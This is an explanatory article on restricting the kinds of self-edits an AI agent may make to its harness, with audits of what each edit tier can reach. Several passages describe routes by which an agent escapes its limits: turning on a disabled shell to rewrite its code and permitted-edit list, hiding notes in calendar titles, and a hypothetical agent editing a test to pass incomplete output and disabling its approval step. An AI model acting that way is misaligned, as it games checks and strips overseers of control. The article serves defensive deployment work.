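# Limiting what an AI agent may change about itself as a safety measure

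## What an agent can change about itself

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in text and returns text. The software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps records between calls and controls when the agent stops. The harness is everything in the agent except the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so it includes prompts, memory, tools, control code and settings.

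*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that "harness" has no settled definition and uses it for the full layer around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same layer the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the code that routes messages, holds state and dispatches work. The broad sense suits decisions about permissions, because whoever deploys an agent has to set permissions for its prompts and memory as well as its code.

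A model's harness greatly affects what it can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold computing cost equal. On a set of software-repair problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness and 28.3% in an optimized one. People built those harnesses by hand, but some agents now edit their own, so the deployer must decide which edits to permit. The permitted edits make up the agent's edit space, also called its self-modification action space.

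### One fault, five edits

A small booking assistant, for example, has a model, a system prompt (instructions that the model reads at the start of every task), a memory file and three tools. `read_calendar` shows the user's appointments. `book` makes a booking. `book_if_free` is slower because it reads the calendar first, and it books only if there is no clash. A control loop sends the task to the model, runs whichever tool the model picks, returns the result to the model and repeats until the model gives a final answer. The assistant keeps picking `book` without checking the calendar, and its user ends up double-booked.

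Five edit spaces, or tiers, cover the range of what a deployer might allow. Each contains an edit that could cure this fault.

| Tier | What the agent may change | An edit against double-booking |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Which installed tools are switched on | Switch off `book`, leaving `book_if_free` |
| Memory writes | Entries in the memory file | Add "Tuesday's booking clashed with the dentist; read the calendar first" |
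| Prompt edits | The wording of the system prompt | Add a standing rule to call `read_calendar` before any booking |
| Typed patches | Whatever a fixed list of operations covers | Apply `ADD_PRECONDITION` to `book`, with the condition `slot_is_free` |
| Arbitrary code rewriting | Any file in the harness | Rewrite the source of `book` so that it always reads the calendar |

The memory entry and the prompt rule work only if the model reads and follows them. The other three edits take effect regardless of what the model recalls. However, unlike a switch, a prompt rule can easily include an exception for users who don't mind a clash. Rewritten code can do all of this, but it can also make changes nobody asked for. For example, the edit that adds the calendar check can also delete the line that logs bookings.

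A typed patch is an edit built from a fixed list of operations, each with a declared target and conditions that a program checks. Here the checker would confirm, before the edited agent runs, that `ADD_PRECONDITION` is on the list, that a tool named `book` exists and that the harness can evaluate the condition `slot_is_free`.

Expressivity, the number of different behaviours an agent can give itself through its permitted edits, roughly increases down the table, but the tiers are not neatly nested. A list of operations that only adds preconditions cannot do what a rewritten prompt can. The size of one edit is also a poor indicator of the reachable set, which is every version of the agent that some sequence of permitted edits can produce.

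Deployers can also set the boundary by scope. In *RobustSGPO*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a system of several cooperating agents with three permission levels: edit one designated agent, edit any existing agent, or add and remove agents and change the routes between them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes Dispach, a working program in which an agent can change even its own selection of tools. One file lists the agent's tools, schedules and other settings. The agent changes a field through a configuration tool, which checks the file against its schema and saves it without asking the user.

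### The self-edit cycle

A self-edit has six steps: run, diagnose, propose, test, accept and persist. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows one self-edit from beginning to end, in a case similar to the booking assistant's.

A user asks for a hotel in San Francisco for April 10 to 12, and the booking fails because company policy blocks corporate cards from April 10 to 15. The system ranks the 12 actions its planner knows by how likely each is to have caused the failure, and hotel booking ranks first. A language model then proposes a typed patch that adds a check before booking that the card is not blocked on those dates. The system scores the patch partly by replaying 20 similar past failures, of which the new condition would have prevented 16. It also checks the patch against two sets of rules, either of which can block it, and runs five sandboxed trials of the patched action,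 which all succeed. The patch scores far above the acceptance threshold, so the system commits it with a record of its origin and instructions for undoing it. The planner tries again, finds the corporate card blocked and picks a personal one. The whole process takes 1 minute 47 seconds.

Across 27 runs, the system accepted every patch it proposed and rolled none back. Those runs show the cycle working but give little evidence of how well the system rejects bad edits. A separate trial produced the right decision on all eight invented patches, four of which were unsafe, but the sample is small.

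Diagnosis is harder than this example suggests. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that a single failed run mixes random slips with real defects in the harness, and that an agent that adds a rule after every failure accumulates contradictory instructions, so they compare many runs. If the model's reasoning identifies the right fix but a tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool works, the information stays intact and the model still fails on each retry, they attribute the failure to the model and propose no edit to the harness.

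The gate is the rule and mechanism that accept or reject a proposed edit. Zhao and colleagues use a simple one. They run the current harness *h* and the candidate *h′* on identical tasks and compute the difference in score:

Δ*J* = score(*h′*) − score(*h*)

The candidate replaces the current version only if Δ*J* exceeds a margin ε, set at 0.05, and the edit passes a safety check. However, an edit can raise the average score while breaking some tasks, for example by fixing five and breaking two. A task that the agent handled before an edit and fails after it is a regression. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a separate suite of tests for regressions, on which an agent should score close to 100%. For the same reason, Shah and Kathrotia's gate accepts an edit only if the changed code runs and performance on held-out tasks does not fall.

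Behind the gate stands the evaluator: the tests, scoring code and records from which the gate judges an edit. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, place it outside anything the agent can edit. An agent may revise its own internal critic, such as a step in which the booking assistant rereads its answer before sending it. It may not touch the test that counts double bookings. *HERA* (2026) draws the line in much the same place. Its optimizer may revise prompts, memory management, tools, skills and control logic, while task specifications, scoring rules, data splits and execution budgets stay out of reach. (Confusingly, engineers often call the software that runs such tests an "evaluation harness". It belongs to the evaluator.)

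A self-edit differs from ordinary adaptation within a task because it persists. Wei and colleagues require that an accepted revision be stored and loaded in a later run, and that the mechanism for making further revisions survive. Learning a reusable procedure can count as revising the harness, but appending to a log under fixed rules does not. Cai and colleagues' system waits for the user to authorize a new version before swapping it in, and automatically restores the old version if the new one fails a health check.

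### Target and form

An edit has a target, which is the part of the harness it changes, and a form, which is how the agent must express it. The target can be memory, prompts, tools or control code. The form can be free, meaning the agent can write anything, or typed. Typed edits are not limited to code or settings, though it is easy to assume they are because the tier names combine target and form.

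Limits on what an agent may change can also apply to written instructions. *Synapse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to skills, which are documents of instructions that an agent follows for a kind of task. One skill told the agent to return a requested value without units. When asked for a company's turnover, the agent answered "41,809.82" where the source document had "41,809.82 crores", so its answer was ten million times too small. Synapse compiles the skill into a partial program that links each instruction to its exact place in the text. The model that repairs the skill can propose only operations on the elements of this program. To fix this kind of fault, the model rewrote the one instruction, and the program guaranteed that the text of every other instruction stayed the same.

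The new wording was ordinary prose, however, and its effect could not be determined from typing. With that wording, a previously correct answer about a receipt gained a comma and failed. The system found this regression by running the test, but accepted the patch because the patched skill passed more validation tests overall.

Other systems also use typed operations but differ widely in what an edit may contain. In *Sports Agent* (2026), an edit to the system prompt must state a general principle and may not introduce particular values or answers. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), on agents for software security, has a short list of typed edits, one of which adds a tool and contains a script. *HarnessX* (2026), from the Darwin Agent Team, lets its editing model insert or replace components at eight defined points in the control loop, but a component can be newly written source code. Hakim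 and colleagues' system is among the strictest, with three categories of edit and a parser that checks each proposal.

Knowing that an agent's edits are typed mainly tells a deployer which part of the agent an edit will change. How well the deployer can predict the edit's effects depends on what the agent may put into the operation. The effects are fairly predictable if the agent supplies a condition from a known vocabulary, and less so if it writes a paragraph. An operation that accepts any script is close to arbitrary code rewriting, even if it is labeled "typed".

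### Interpreted state and executable code

Wei and colleagues divide edits differently, by the role of the edited part rather than the language it is written in. Some edits change interpreted state, which consists of instructions, stored experience, and the order in which the agent uses existing capabilities. Others change executable parts, which determine how a tool works, how the control loop runs, or which component supplies a service such as memory storage. A script that only puts existing tools in a new order therefore counts as interpreted state. Tidying the entries in the booking assistant's memory file also changes interpreted state, while rewriting the function that retrieves those entries changes an executable part.

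Tool selection, memory writes and prompt edits are therefore interpreted changes, while arbitrary code rewriting extends to executable ones. Typed patches can be either, depending on what they target and contain.

Cai and colleagues argue that the difference limits what an agent can repair. If the control code sends a message to the wrong place or runs two steps in the wrong order, no change to a prompt can fix the bug. They add that agents follow instructions less reliably as text accumulates over weeks of use, while code keeps working the same way, and that code can achieve whatever a prompt edit can. This is a good argument about which faults an agent can fix, but they don't estimate how often such faults occur, and faulty code runs just as consistently as correct code.

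An agent can also change its model's weights. Ren and colleagues treat this as a separate path to self-improvement that is slower, more expensive and harder to reverse than editing the harness. Weight changes matter to the choice of edit space when harness edits lead to them, as in *HarnessX*, which also uses the records of its harness experiments to train the model.

### From self-rewriting programs to evolving harnesses

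The idea is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it through EURISKO and through Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-referential learning from 1987 onward. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb and relied on its user to remove the bad ones. By the mid-1990s, Schmidhuber's work included a method for undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved the rewrite useful.

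Language models made self-modifying agents practical because they can read and write the code that runs them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own Python code, and they judged the edits with benchmark tests instead of proofs. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the agent could not change the process that chose which versions to build on.

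In 2026 the harness became the usual object of study. Shah and Kathrotia describe three generations: engineers tuning harnesses by hand, programs that search over prompts and workflows, and systems that rewrite the running code. They catalogue more than a dozen of the last kind. In many of these a separate coding model writes the edits, while in others the agent's own model does. The deployer faces much the same problem either way, because a model's proposals change how the agent will later behave. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

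### Three questions for the deployer

The performance an agent loses in each tier, compared with freely rewriting its code, may be smaller than the difference in permissions suggests. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the edits a system permits from those its model generates, and observe that a model with wide permissions can keep producing familiar rewrites of instructions.

A narrower tier makes edits more verifiable, meaning that a deployer can establish more about their effects, by proof or by testing, before adopting them. A program can instantly check the precondition on `book`, but nobody can check a new paragraph in the system prompt that way, and a rewritten control loop may need both analysis and a long series of trials.

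Staged widening starts an agent in a narrow tier and grants it wider ones as evidence accumulates. It assumes that a record of good edits in one tier is evidence of how the agent will edit in the next, and that someone can judge the record as a whole. Gertler and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption. They imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, later gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step that governed the tool. No single edit necessarily shows the full loss of control, so a reviewer who looks at them one at a time could approve all three.

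## Finding out what each kind of edit can really reach

A deployer who knows only the form of the permitted edits can't predict where a series of edits like the one in Gertler and colleagues' example can lead. One line in a memory file can cause a program to run, and an operation with a declared type can deliver several hundred lines of code. An edit's effect depends on what reads the edited item and what that reader can do.

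### The reachable set

Let *a*₀ be the agent as deployed, and let *E*(*a*) be the edits that an agent *a* can make to itself. Each edit *e* turns *a* into a new agent, *e*(*a*). The agents within reach of zero edits, one edit, two edits and so on form a growing series of sets:

*R*₀ = {*a*₀}

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*e*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *R*ₙ, *e* ∈ *E*(*a*)}

The reachable set *R* is the union of all the sets in the series. Mathematicians call it the closure of {*a*₀} under the edits, which is the smallest set that contains *a*₀ and that no edit leads out of.

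*E* depends on *a* because an edit can change the agent's permissions. In Dispach, for example, the agent controls its own tool list. *E* must also include every lasting change to the harness that the agent can cause through an ordinary tool call. If one of the agent's tools can overwrite the system prompt, prompt edits belong in *E*, even if the deployer never meant to permit them.

*HarnessX* models self-improvement in a similar way, with harness configurations as states and edits as functions from one configuration to another. A gate then accepts or rejects each edit. Since a gate can only remove paths, the agents reachable through accepted edits are a subset of *R*. *R* is still worth working out first, without the gate, because it shows what the agent could become if the gate wrongly accepts edits.

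A small edit space can have a very large reachable set. The booking assistant can turn each of its three tools on or off, so tool selection lets it reach eight different agents. With 20 tools, it could reach more than a million. If the assistant may add or delete one character at the end of its system prompt, it has only about a hundred possible edits at each step, but repeated edits can produce any of roughly 10¹⁹⁸ texts of 100 characters, as well as longer ones.

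Even when the permitted edits are large, the reachable set can be small. If a deployer lets the assistant swap its whole prompt for any of 50 reviewed prompts, the assistant can reach at most 51 prompts, including the original, and somebody can read and test them all.

However, the number of possible edits is only a rough guide to how much they can change the agent. Most of those 10¹⁹⁸ texts are gibberish, and a single switch can matter enormously if it turns on the wrong tool.

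### From a memory note to running code

Suppose the booking assistant may edit only its memory, but has a shell, `run_shell`, which is a tool that runs text commands. During one task it uses the shell to save a short script, `check.py`. It then adds a memory entry: "Before booking, run `python3 check.py`." At the start of every later task, the model reads the entry and, if it complies, sends the command to the shell. The assistant now has a new tool, although its tool list hasn't changed and its memory file has gained only one line.

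Text in an agent's memory can act as a program even if the agent has no shell. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans connected a language model to a simple store of named text entries. On each cycle, a loop fetches the entry named `op`, fills in any other entries it refers to and sends the result to the model. It then saves any assignments it finds in the model's output, such as a new value for some entry. Often one of these replaces `op`, so the model's output sets its next instruction. The code around the model only matches patterns, splices text and adds or subtracts whole numbers. In such a store, an instruction differs from an ordinary note only in that the loop fetches it as the next prompt.

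Cai and colleagues rely on the combination of prompt text and shell access in MOSS, their system for rewriting an agent's source code. They add a paragraph to the agent's system prompt that points to a document describing a command named `moss evo`. The agent can run this command in its built-in shell to start a rewrite of its own source code, which a separate coding program carries out.

The case study also suggests that an agent with a shell will use it for much more than a deployer intended. The agent routinely used general command execution instead of the specialized tools built for the job, and combined several lookups into one shell command.

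### Typed patches that carry a script

In *Reinforcement Building*, an optimizer model can propose up to six typed edits at a time to the harness of an agent that repairs security flaws. Some types of edit are tightly limited. `set_entry`, for example, only sets which agent receives the task first. But `add_tool` takes a description and a script, and the script can be any program. For one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, the optimizer ended up with three Python tools of 115, 227 and 384 lines. The longest rebuilds the software under repair, runs the known attack against it again and reports whether the fix worked.

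The type of such an edit determines where the tool goes, but not what it does. The system also tries each new tool in several test environments, which shows whether it runs there but not everything it could do elsewhere. What a tool can reach is ultimately limited by the container, an isolated environment in which the agent and its tools run. The system blocks downloads from the container.

The agent already had a shell in that container, so in principle the new scripts let it do nothing it couldn't already do with shell commands. But when the researchers removed the three tools and pointed the agent back to plain shell commands, its success rate fell by 30.4 percentage points. A reachable set contains everything an agent could become or do, however unlikely, so two agents with the same reachable set can behave very differently.

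The typed edits in *HarnessX* have a similar gap. Its rules fix what a component may change at each point in the control loop. At the end of a step, a component can only read. Just before a tool runs, it can change the tool's input and an approval flag, so an edit could obey every rule and still affect which actions go ahead. The rules cover only what a component passes to the rest of the loop, so by themselves they would not stop its code from, say, writing to a file while it runs. *HarnessX* distinguishes type safety, which its edits have, from behavioral safety, which they may lack.

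### A switch that turns on an interpreter

Tool selection, in which the agent writes nothing, is the safest tier only if every tool on the list is narrow. One broad tool can be more dangerous than a million combinations of narrow ones. Suppose the deployer of the booking assistant has installed `run_shell` for maintenance and left it switched off. An assistant that may choose its tools can switch it on with one edit. If the shell runs under the same operating-system account as the harness, the assistant can then rewrite its prompt, its tools and its control loop.

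Some tools are interpreters even though their names don't suggest it, such as a spreadsheet tool that runs macros, a database tool that accepts stored procedures, or a "workflow" tool that executes saved steps. For each tool on the list, the deployer has to check whether any of its inputs can contain instructions that something will carry out.

### Choosing from a list of legal edits

Synapse, Li and colleagues' system for repairing written skills, restricts the model further. An ordinary program, the host, first works out which operations are legal at each place in the skill. For instance, it allows the model to remove a link between two instructions only if that link exists. The model then picks a place, an operation and the new content, and the host checks the choice again before changing the skill. In two recorded runs, 37 of the model's 38 proposals passed this check.

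The two systems' operations differ most in what the model fills in:

| System | Operation | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Building | Grant or revoke delegation | Two agents |
| Reinforcement Building | Choose the entry agent | One agent |
| Reinforcement Building | Add a note | Text that every agent reads |
| Reinforcement Building | Add or edit an agent | Instructions, tools and limits |
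| Reinforcement Building | Add or edit a tool | A description and a script |
| Synapse | Delete an instruction | Nothing beyond the choice of instruction |
| Synapse | Change how binding an instruction is | MUST, SHOULD, MAY or NEVER |
| Synapse | Change a condition | The wording of the condition |
| Synapse | Add, change or remove a link between instructions | Wording for the instruction that expresses the link, plus the new link if there is one |
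| Synapse | Add or rewrite an instruction | Any text |

Synapse limits where an edit can land much more than what it can mean, because two of the most useful operations accept any text.

Even limiting an edit to a choice among four words requires some care. A skill with 20 instructions, each labeled with one of the four words, has about 1.1 trillion reachable versions. A deployer can describe them all in one sentence, which is a great advantage over free text, but some of them change "MUST check the calendar" to "NEVER check the calendar".

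The gate in Synapse also limits how many patches can be accepted. Each accepted patch must raise the number of validation tests passed, so there can't be more accepted patches than validation tests that the original skill fails. One of the two benchmarks has 53 validation tests, so the system can accept at most 53 patches there. However, the set of skills it can reach may still be large, because each patch can contain any paragraph.

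Li and colleagues tested Synapse on single-turn question answering, where a bad instruction leads to a wrong answer. The same rewritten instruction could do far more harm in a skill read by an agent with shell access, although the operation, its type and the host's checks would be the same.

### What prompting alone can compute

Several theoretical results suggest that a prompt edit can make a model carry out a wide range of algorithms, even though it leaves the model's weights and the harness's code unchanged. These results compare a prompted model with a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any algorithm written on its memory tape.

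Schuurmans obtained the earliest of these results for an existing language model. On its own, a model that reads texts of limited length is only as powerful as a finite automaton, but with the memory loop described above, Flan-U-PaLM 540B could simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Schuurmans proved this by running the model on all 29 cases the simulation requires and checking each output. The proof assumes unlimited memory. The result also took considerable work, since some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

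Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the separate memory. They used a Lag system, a model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the symbols at the front, applies a matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end and moves forward. With one fixed system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a Lag system that can simulate any computer.

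In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules and found a system prompt with which a Llama 4 model executes every one. They got the same result from models with random, untrained weights, after training a separate code to translate the symbols into suitable inputs. They conclude that training makes a model's computing power easier to use through ordinary language but doesn't create it.

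In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that there is a single Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) of fixed size that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program in a tiny language, with instructions such as "move left", "write 0" and "jump to step *k*", and the Transformer runs it by writing out intermediate steps. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine needs on the order of *t* log *t* steps of output.

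These results assume conditions that no deployed agent fully meets. Qiu and colleagues designed their Transformer's weights for the purpose. They assume exact arithmetic, with precision that grows with input length and running time, and simplified attention that looks only at the highest-scoring positions. The studies of existing models avoid those assumptions but have the model always choose its most probable next token. Those without a separate memory also need an outer loop that feeds the model a string of unlimited length. Real agents have limits on steps and text, and many choose tokens partly at random. If a model carried out each step correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would finish a 1,000-step computation without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

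A prompt can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Lewandowski and colleagues call the ease of finding one "programmability" and accept that the search can be hard when the prompt is long and has little structure.

All of these results concern computation, which is their most important limit for deciding on permissions. The right prompt could in principle make the booking assistant work out a chess move or the digits of pi, but it couldn't make the assistant delete a file without a tool that deletes files. The theory is therefore a good reason not to treat prompt edits as computationally simple, but it doesn't suggest that they can get around missing privileges.

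### Is source code a superset of every text edit?

Cai and colleagues sum up their case for source-code edits by calling code a "strict superset of every text-mutable scope". They also note that code is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation.

Code edits are correctly described as a "strict superset" of prompt edits in terms of what each can represent. The code that assembles the model's input can insert any sentence that a prompt edit could, but a prompt edit cannot repair a faulty control loop if the agent cannot run or write code.

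Turing-completeness is the weaker part of the argument, because prompted models are also Turing-complete under the assumptions above. Source code adds control over steps that run without calling the model, along with the privileges of the process that runs them.

If the agent has a shell that can write to the harness's files, a prompt edit can lead the model to make any code edit. Prompt edits and code edits can then reach the same changes, and differ only in that going through the prompt is less reliable.

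What each kind of edit can reach depends on the machine's setup. In MOSS, the agent runs inside a container, while the coding program that edits the source runs outside it. Memory, credentials and agent settings share a storage volume that survives when a new version replaces the container. Any change the agent's shell makes to files in the container would disappear at the next replacement, but a change to the settings on the volume would persist. If the agent can write its memory there, the deployer needs to know whether it can also write the settings and read the credentials.

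The source-code fix that raised MOSS's scores on four test tasks has two parts. One blocks a certain pattern of shell command before it runs, which works regardless of what the model does. The other attaches a written hint to some tool results. Although source code adds the hint, its effect depends on the model, just as the effect of a line in the prompt does.

### Auditing an edit space

The definition of the reachable set leads to a practical audit. Listing every reachable agent is usually impossible, but a deployer can list every item that the agent could eventually change:

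1. List each lasting item that the agent can write, through either a permitted edit or an ordinary tool call.
2. Identify what reads each item, such as the model, the control loop, an interpreter or the gate.
3. Write down what that reader can do, including the tools open to it, its network access and the account it runs under.
4. Add every item that those readers can write, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the additions. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

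The audit always ends, because a system has a finite number of files, settings and data stores. It is designed to overestimate what each edit can reach, since it treats the model as able to do anything its tools allow. No method can give an exact answer in every case, because a method that could decide whether any given program will ever write to a certain file would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

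For example, the booking assistant might have `run_shell` installed but switched off, and the shell might run under the same account as the harness. The only changes the deployer permits are tool selection and memory writes.

| Item | What reads it | What the reader can do | Can the assistant change it? | And with `run_shell` uninstalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool switches | Control loop | Offer the model any installed tool | Yes, by a permitted edit | Yes, by a permitted edit |
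| Memory file | Model | Call any active tool | Yes, by a permitted edit | Yes, by a permitted edit |
| Calendar entries | Model, through `read_calendar` | Call any active tool | Yes, through `book` | Yes, through `book` |
| System prompt | Model | Call any active tool | Yes, through the shell | No |
| Source code of the tools | Python interpreter | Anything the harness's account can do | Yes, through the shell | No |
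| Control loop | Python interpreter | Anything the harness's account can do | Yes, through the shell | No |
| List of permitted edits | Gate | Accept or reject later edits | Yes, through the shell | No |

This assistant can rewrite any code, including the list that is supposed to restrict it, even though it is formally allowed only the two narrowest tiers of edits. Leaving the shell switched off doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can switch it on.

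The calendar is easier to overlook. If a booking can have a title, the assistant can write itself a note in the title and read it in a later task. The assistant would keep this second memory even if memory writes were forbidden and it had no shell.

Uninstalling the shell puts four of the seven items out of reach without changing the permitted edits. If the assistant needs a shell, the deployer can run the shell under a separate account that can't write to the harness and has only its own scratch folder. The prompt, the tools' code, the control loop and the list of permitted edits then drop out of the closure, and the scratch folder joins it. The assistant could still make itself new tools by writing a memory entry that points to a script in that folder, but they would run with the shell account's privileges instead of the harness's. Installing another tool or widening an account's access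 calls for a new audit, because either can enlarge the closure even if the permitted edits stay the same.

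## Estimating the performance lost by allowing fewer kinds of edit

An audit of the reachable set shows what an agent could become, but not how much worse it will perform if the deployer forbids some kinds of edit. That loss is hard to measure because a self-editing agent can also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to its permissions.

### Three sources of shortfall

In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) separate these reasons by comparing four agents by their risk *R*, the average loss over a user's tasks. The loss might be 1 when the agent breaks one of the user's rules and 0 when it doesn't.

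- The *ideal* agent does exactly what the user wants, with no limits on its model or harness.
- The *best permitted* agent has the best harness that the edit space can express.
- The *best-fitting* agent has the permitted harness that agrees most closely with the feedback so far.
- The *deployed* agent has the harness that the self-editing process actually produced.

The total shortfall is the sum of three gaps:

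*R*(deployed) − *R*(ideal) = [*R*(best permitted) − *R*(ideal)] + [*R*(best-fitting) − *R*(best permitted)] + [*R*(deployed) − *R*(best-fitting)]

From left to right, the brackets contain the approximation error, the generalization error and the optimization error.

Suppose the booking assistant may change only its memory. If no memory entry could make it add up travel times correctly, it has an approximation error. It makes a generalization error if the user complains about two early meetings, both on Mondays, and it stores "never book before 10", which fits both complaints but is wrong about the other days. If the complaints clearly point to Mondays and the assistant still writes a muddled entry, it makes an optimization error.

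Only the approximation error is performance lost by restricting the agent to a narrow tier. If a wider tier includes everything in a narrower one, widening can lower this error but never raise it. The other two errors can rise or fall, since a larger edit space also gives the agent more ways to misread a handful of complaints. The difference in score between two self-edited agents therefore mixes all three errors, and the agent with fewer permissions can even score higher.

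Gan and colleagues show how much the other two errors can matter. In one experiment they gave an agent between 0 and 150 lines of memory about eight user preferences. The agent broke about 77% of the applicable rules with no memory and 20% with ten lines, but 25% to 27% with 20 or more lines, even though every line concerned a relevant preference. They explain the pattern with a simplified model in which a user has *d* yes-or-no preferences, the memory holds *L* entries, and the agent gets *n* pieces of feedback, each correct with probability ½ + γ. The expected shortfall is then at most

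max(*d* − *L*, 0)/*d* + *L* · exp(−2γ²⌊*n*/*L*⌋)

The fraction is the share of preferences that don't fit in the memory. The exponential term grows with *L* because the same feedback has to support more entries.

In another experiment, the agent learned five preferences from complaints over 24 tasks. It violated 88% of the applicable preferences with no memory and 7% when the researchers wrote the preferences out for it. The two best learning methods, both of which edit memory, ended near 48%. At most 7 points of that can be approximation error. Some of the rest comes from missing information, because the complaints never included the exact text that two of the preferences required. A method that turned complaints into automatic checks, and so was not limited to memory, did worse, ending near 57%. A deployer who saw only the 48% might blame the restriction to memory edits, but better feedback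 would have helped far more than wider permissions.

### Rules that text can carry and rules that need computation

One way to isolate the approximation error is to write the best instruction by hand, instead of learning it, and count the failures that remain. Gan and colleagues did this with AppWorld-P, a test in which an agent handles tasks in simulated apps while a program checks whether it follows the user's preferences. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make only one app call at a time and had to write out every value in the call, with no interpreter to do arithmetic.

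Text in the model's context was enough for two formatting preferences. Stating the preference there cut the violation rate from 1.00 to 0.07 for a private format for payment notes, and from 1.00 to 0.00 for signing text messages with the user's first name. The note format even required a small calculation, because it included a code that depended on whether the amount in whole dollars was odd or even.

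Three other preferences required exact computation or a record of past actions, and the agent still violated them often when they were stated clearly. The researchers then tried two additions to the harness. The first was a checker that rejected attempts that broke the rule and gave the agent up to three attempts in total, without revealing the right answer. The second was more elaborate and did the computation itself.

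| Preference | Stated in context | With a checker | With computed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End each text message with a checksum based on its length | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pay with the card the user habitually uses | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| End each payment note with the total paid to that person so far | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers support a difference between text and code, with some qualifications. The researchers sorted the preferences into easy and hard groups by whether a clear statement worked, so the existence of two groups is not a finding. The checker also gave the agent more attempts. With four or five cards, three guesses by elimination would miss the right one 25% to 40% of the time, so the checker's 0.39 on the habitual card may reflect little more than the extra attempts. An agent with a shell could also have computed the checksum without changing its harness.

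Gan and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of behaviors acquired in training and assume that text in its context only changes the proportions of the mixture. Under that assumption, no text can produce a behavior that lies outside every possible mixture, but code that computes or rewrites the agent's actions can. The result depends heavily on the assumption, because Qiu and colleagues proved that the right prompt can make a suitable model carry out any computation. In practice, then, the theorem describes cases where nobody can find such a prompt or the model can't follow it reliably.

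The researchers built the checkers and the computing harnesses themselves, so the experiment measures how much performance an agent loses without such code, regardless of who writes it. For the habitual card, the code counted which card the user had accepted most often and put the answer into the model's context. A deployer could install such a counter and still let the agent edit only its memory. The approximation error of a narrow tier therefore depends on which tools people have already installed, and a good library can greatly reduce that error.

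### A coding agent with seven editable parts

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of wide edit rights. The coding agent started with a single shell tool. A second agent could edit seven types of component, each stored in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between steps of the control loop), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory.

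In each round, the coding agent attempted each of the 89 difficult command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. Another agent condensed the logs into reports on what had gone wrong. The editing agent then changed the harness and recorded the evidence for each edit, the tasks it expected the edit to fix and the tasks the edit might break. In the next round, these predictions were compared with the results, and edits that hadn't worked were undone. All three agents used GPT-5.4.

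Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Among human-designed harnesses, OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9%, Terminus-2 scored 62.9% and OpenCode scored 47.2%. Lin and colleagues also started from the same harness and ran two methods that improve only the text the model reads. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, ended at 68.9%, slightly below the start. Training-Free GRPO, which adds guidance drawn from successful runs, reached 72.3%. On these figures, editing only the text scored 5 to 8 points lower than using the full set of edits.

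The next experiment complicates that estimate. Lin and colleagues put one evolved component at a time into the original harness, which had completed 62 of 89 tasks (69.7%). With the evolved memory, just 12 lessons about awkward cases, the agent completed 67 tasks (75.3%). The evolved shell tool, which had grown to 1,364 lines of code, reached 73.0%, and the middleware reached 71.9%. The evolved system prompt, with 79 lines of general working rules, lowered the score to 67.4%.

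Memory alone produced more than three-quarters of the 7.3-point gain from all the components together, and the remaining 1.7 points amount to only one or two tasks. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, which is more than the combined gain. Lin and colleagues found that several components prompted the agent to recheck its work, so combining them wasted steps on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the full harness.

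An agent allowed to edit only its memory might not have reached 75.3%. The editing agent wrote those 12 lessons while it was also changing the tools and middleware, and it might have written different ones without those changes. The system prompt's rules relied on the other evolved parts, so testing the prompt without them probably understates what prompt edits can do. The experiment was also a single campaign, and Lin and colleagues chose the best version by its score on the tasks used to develop it.

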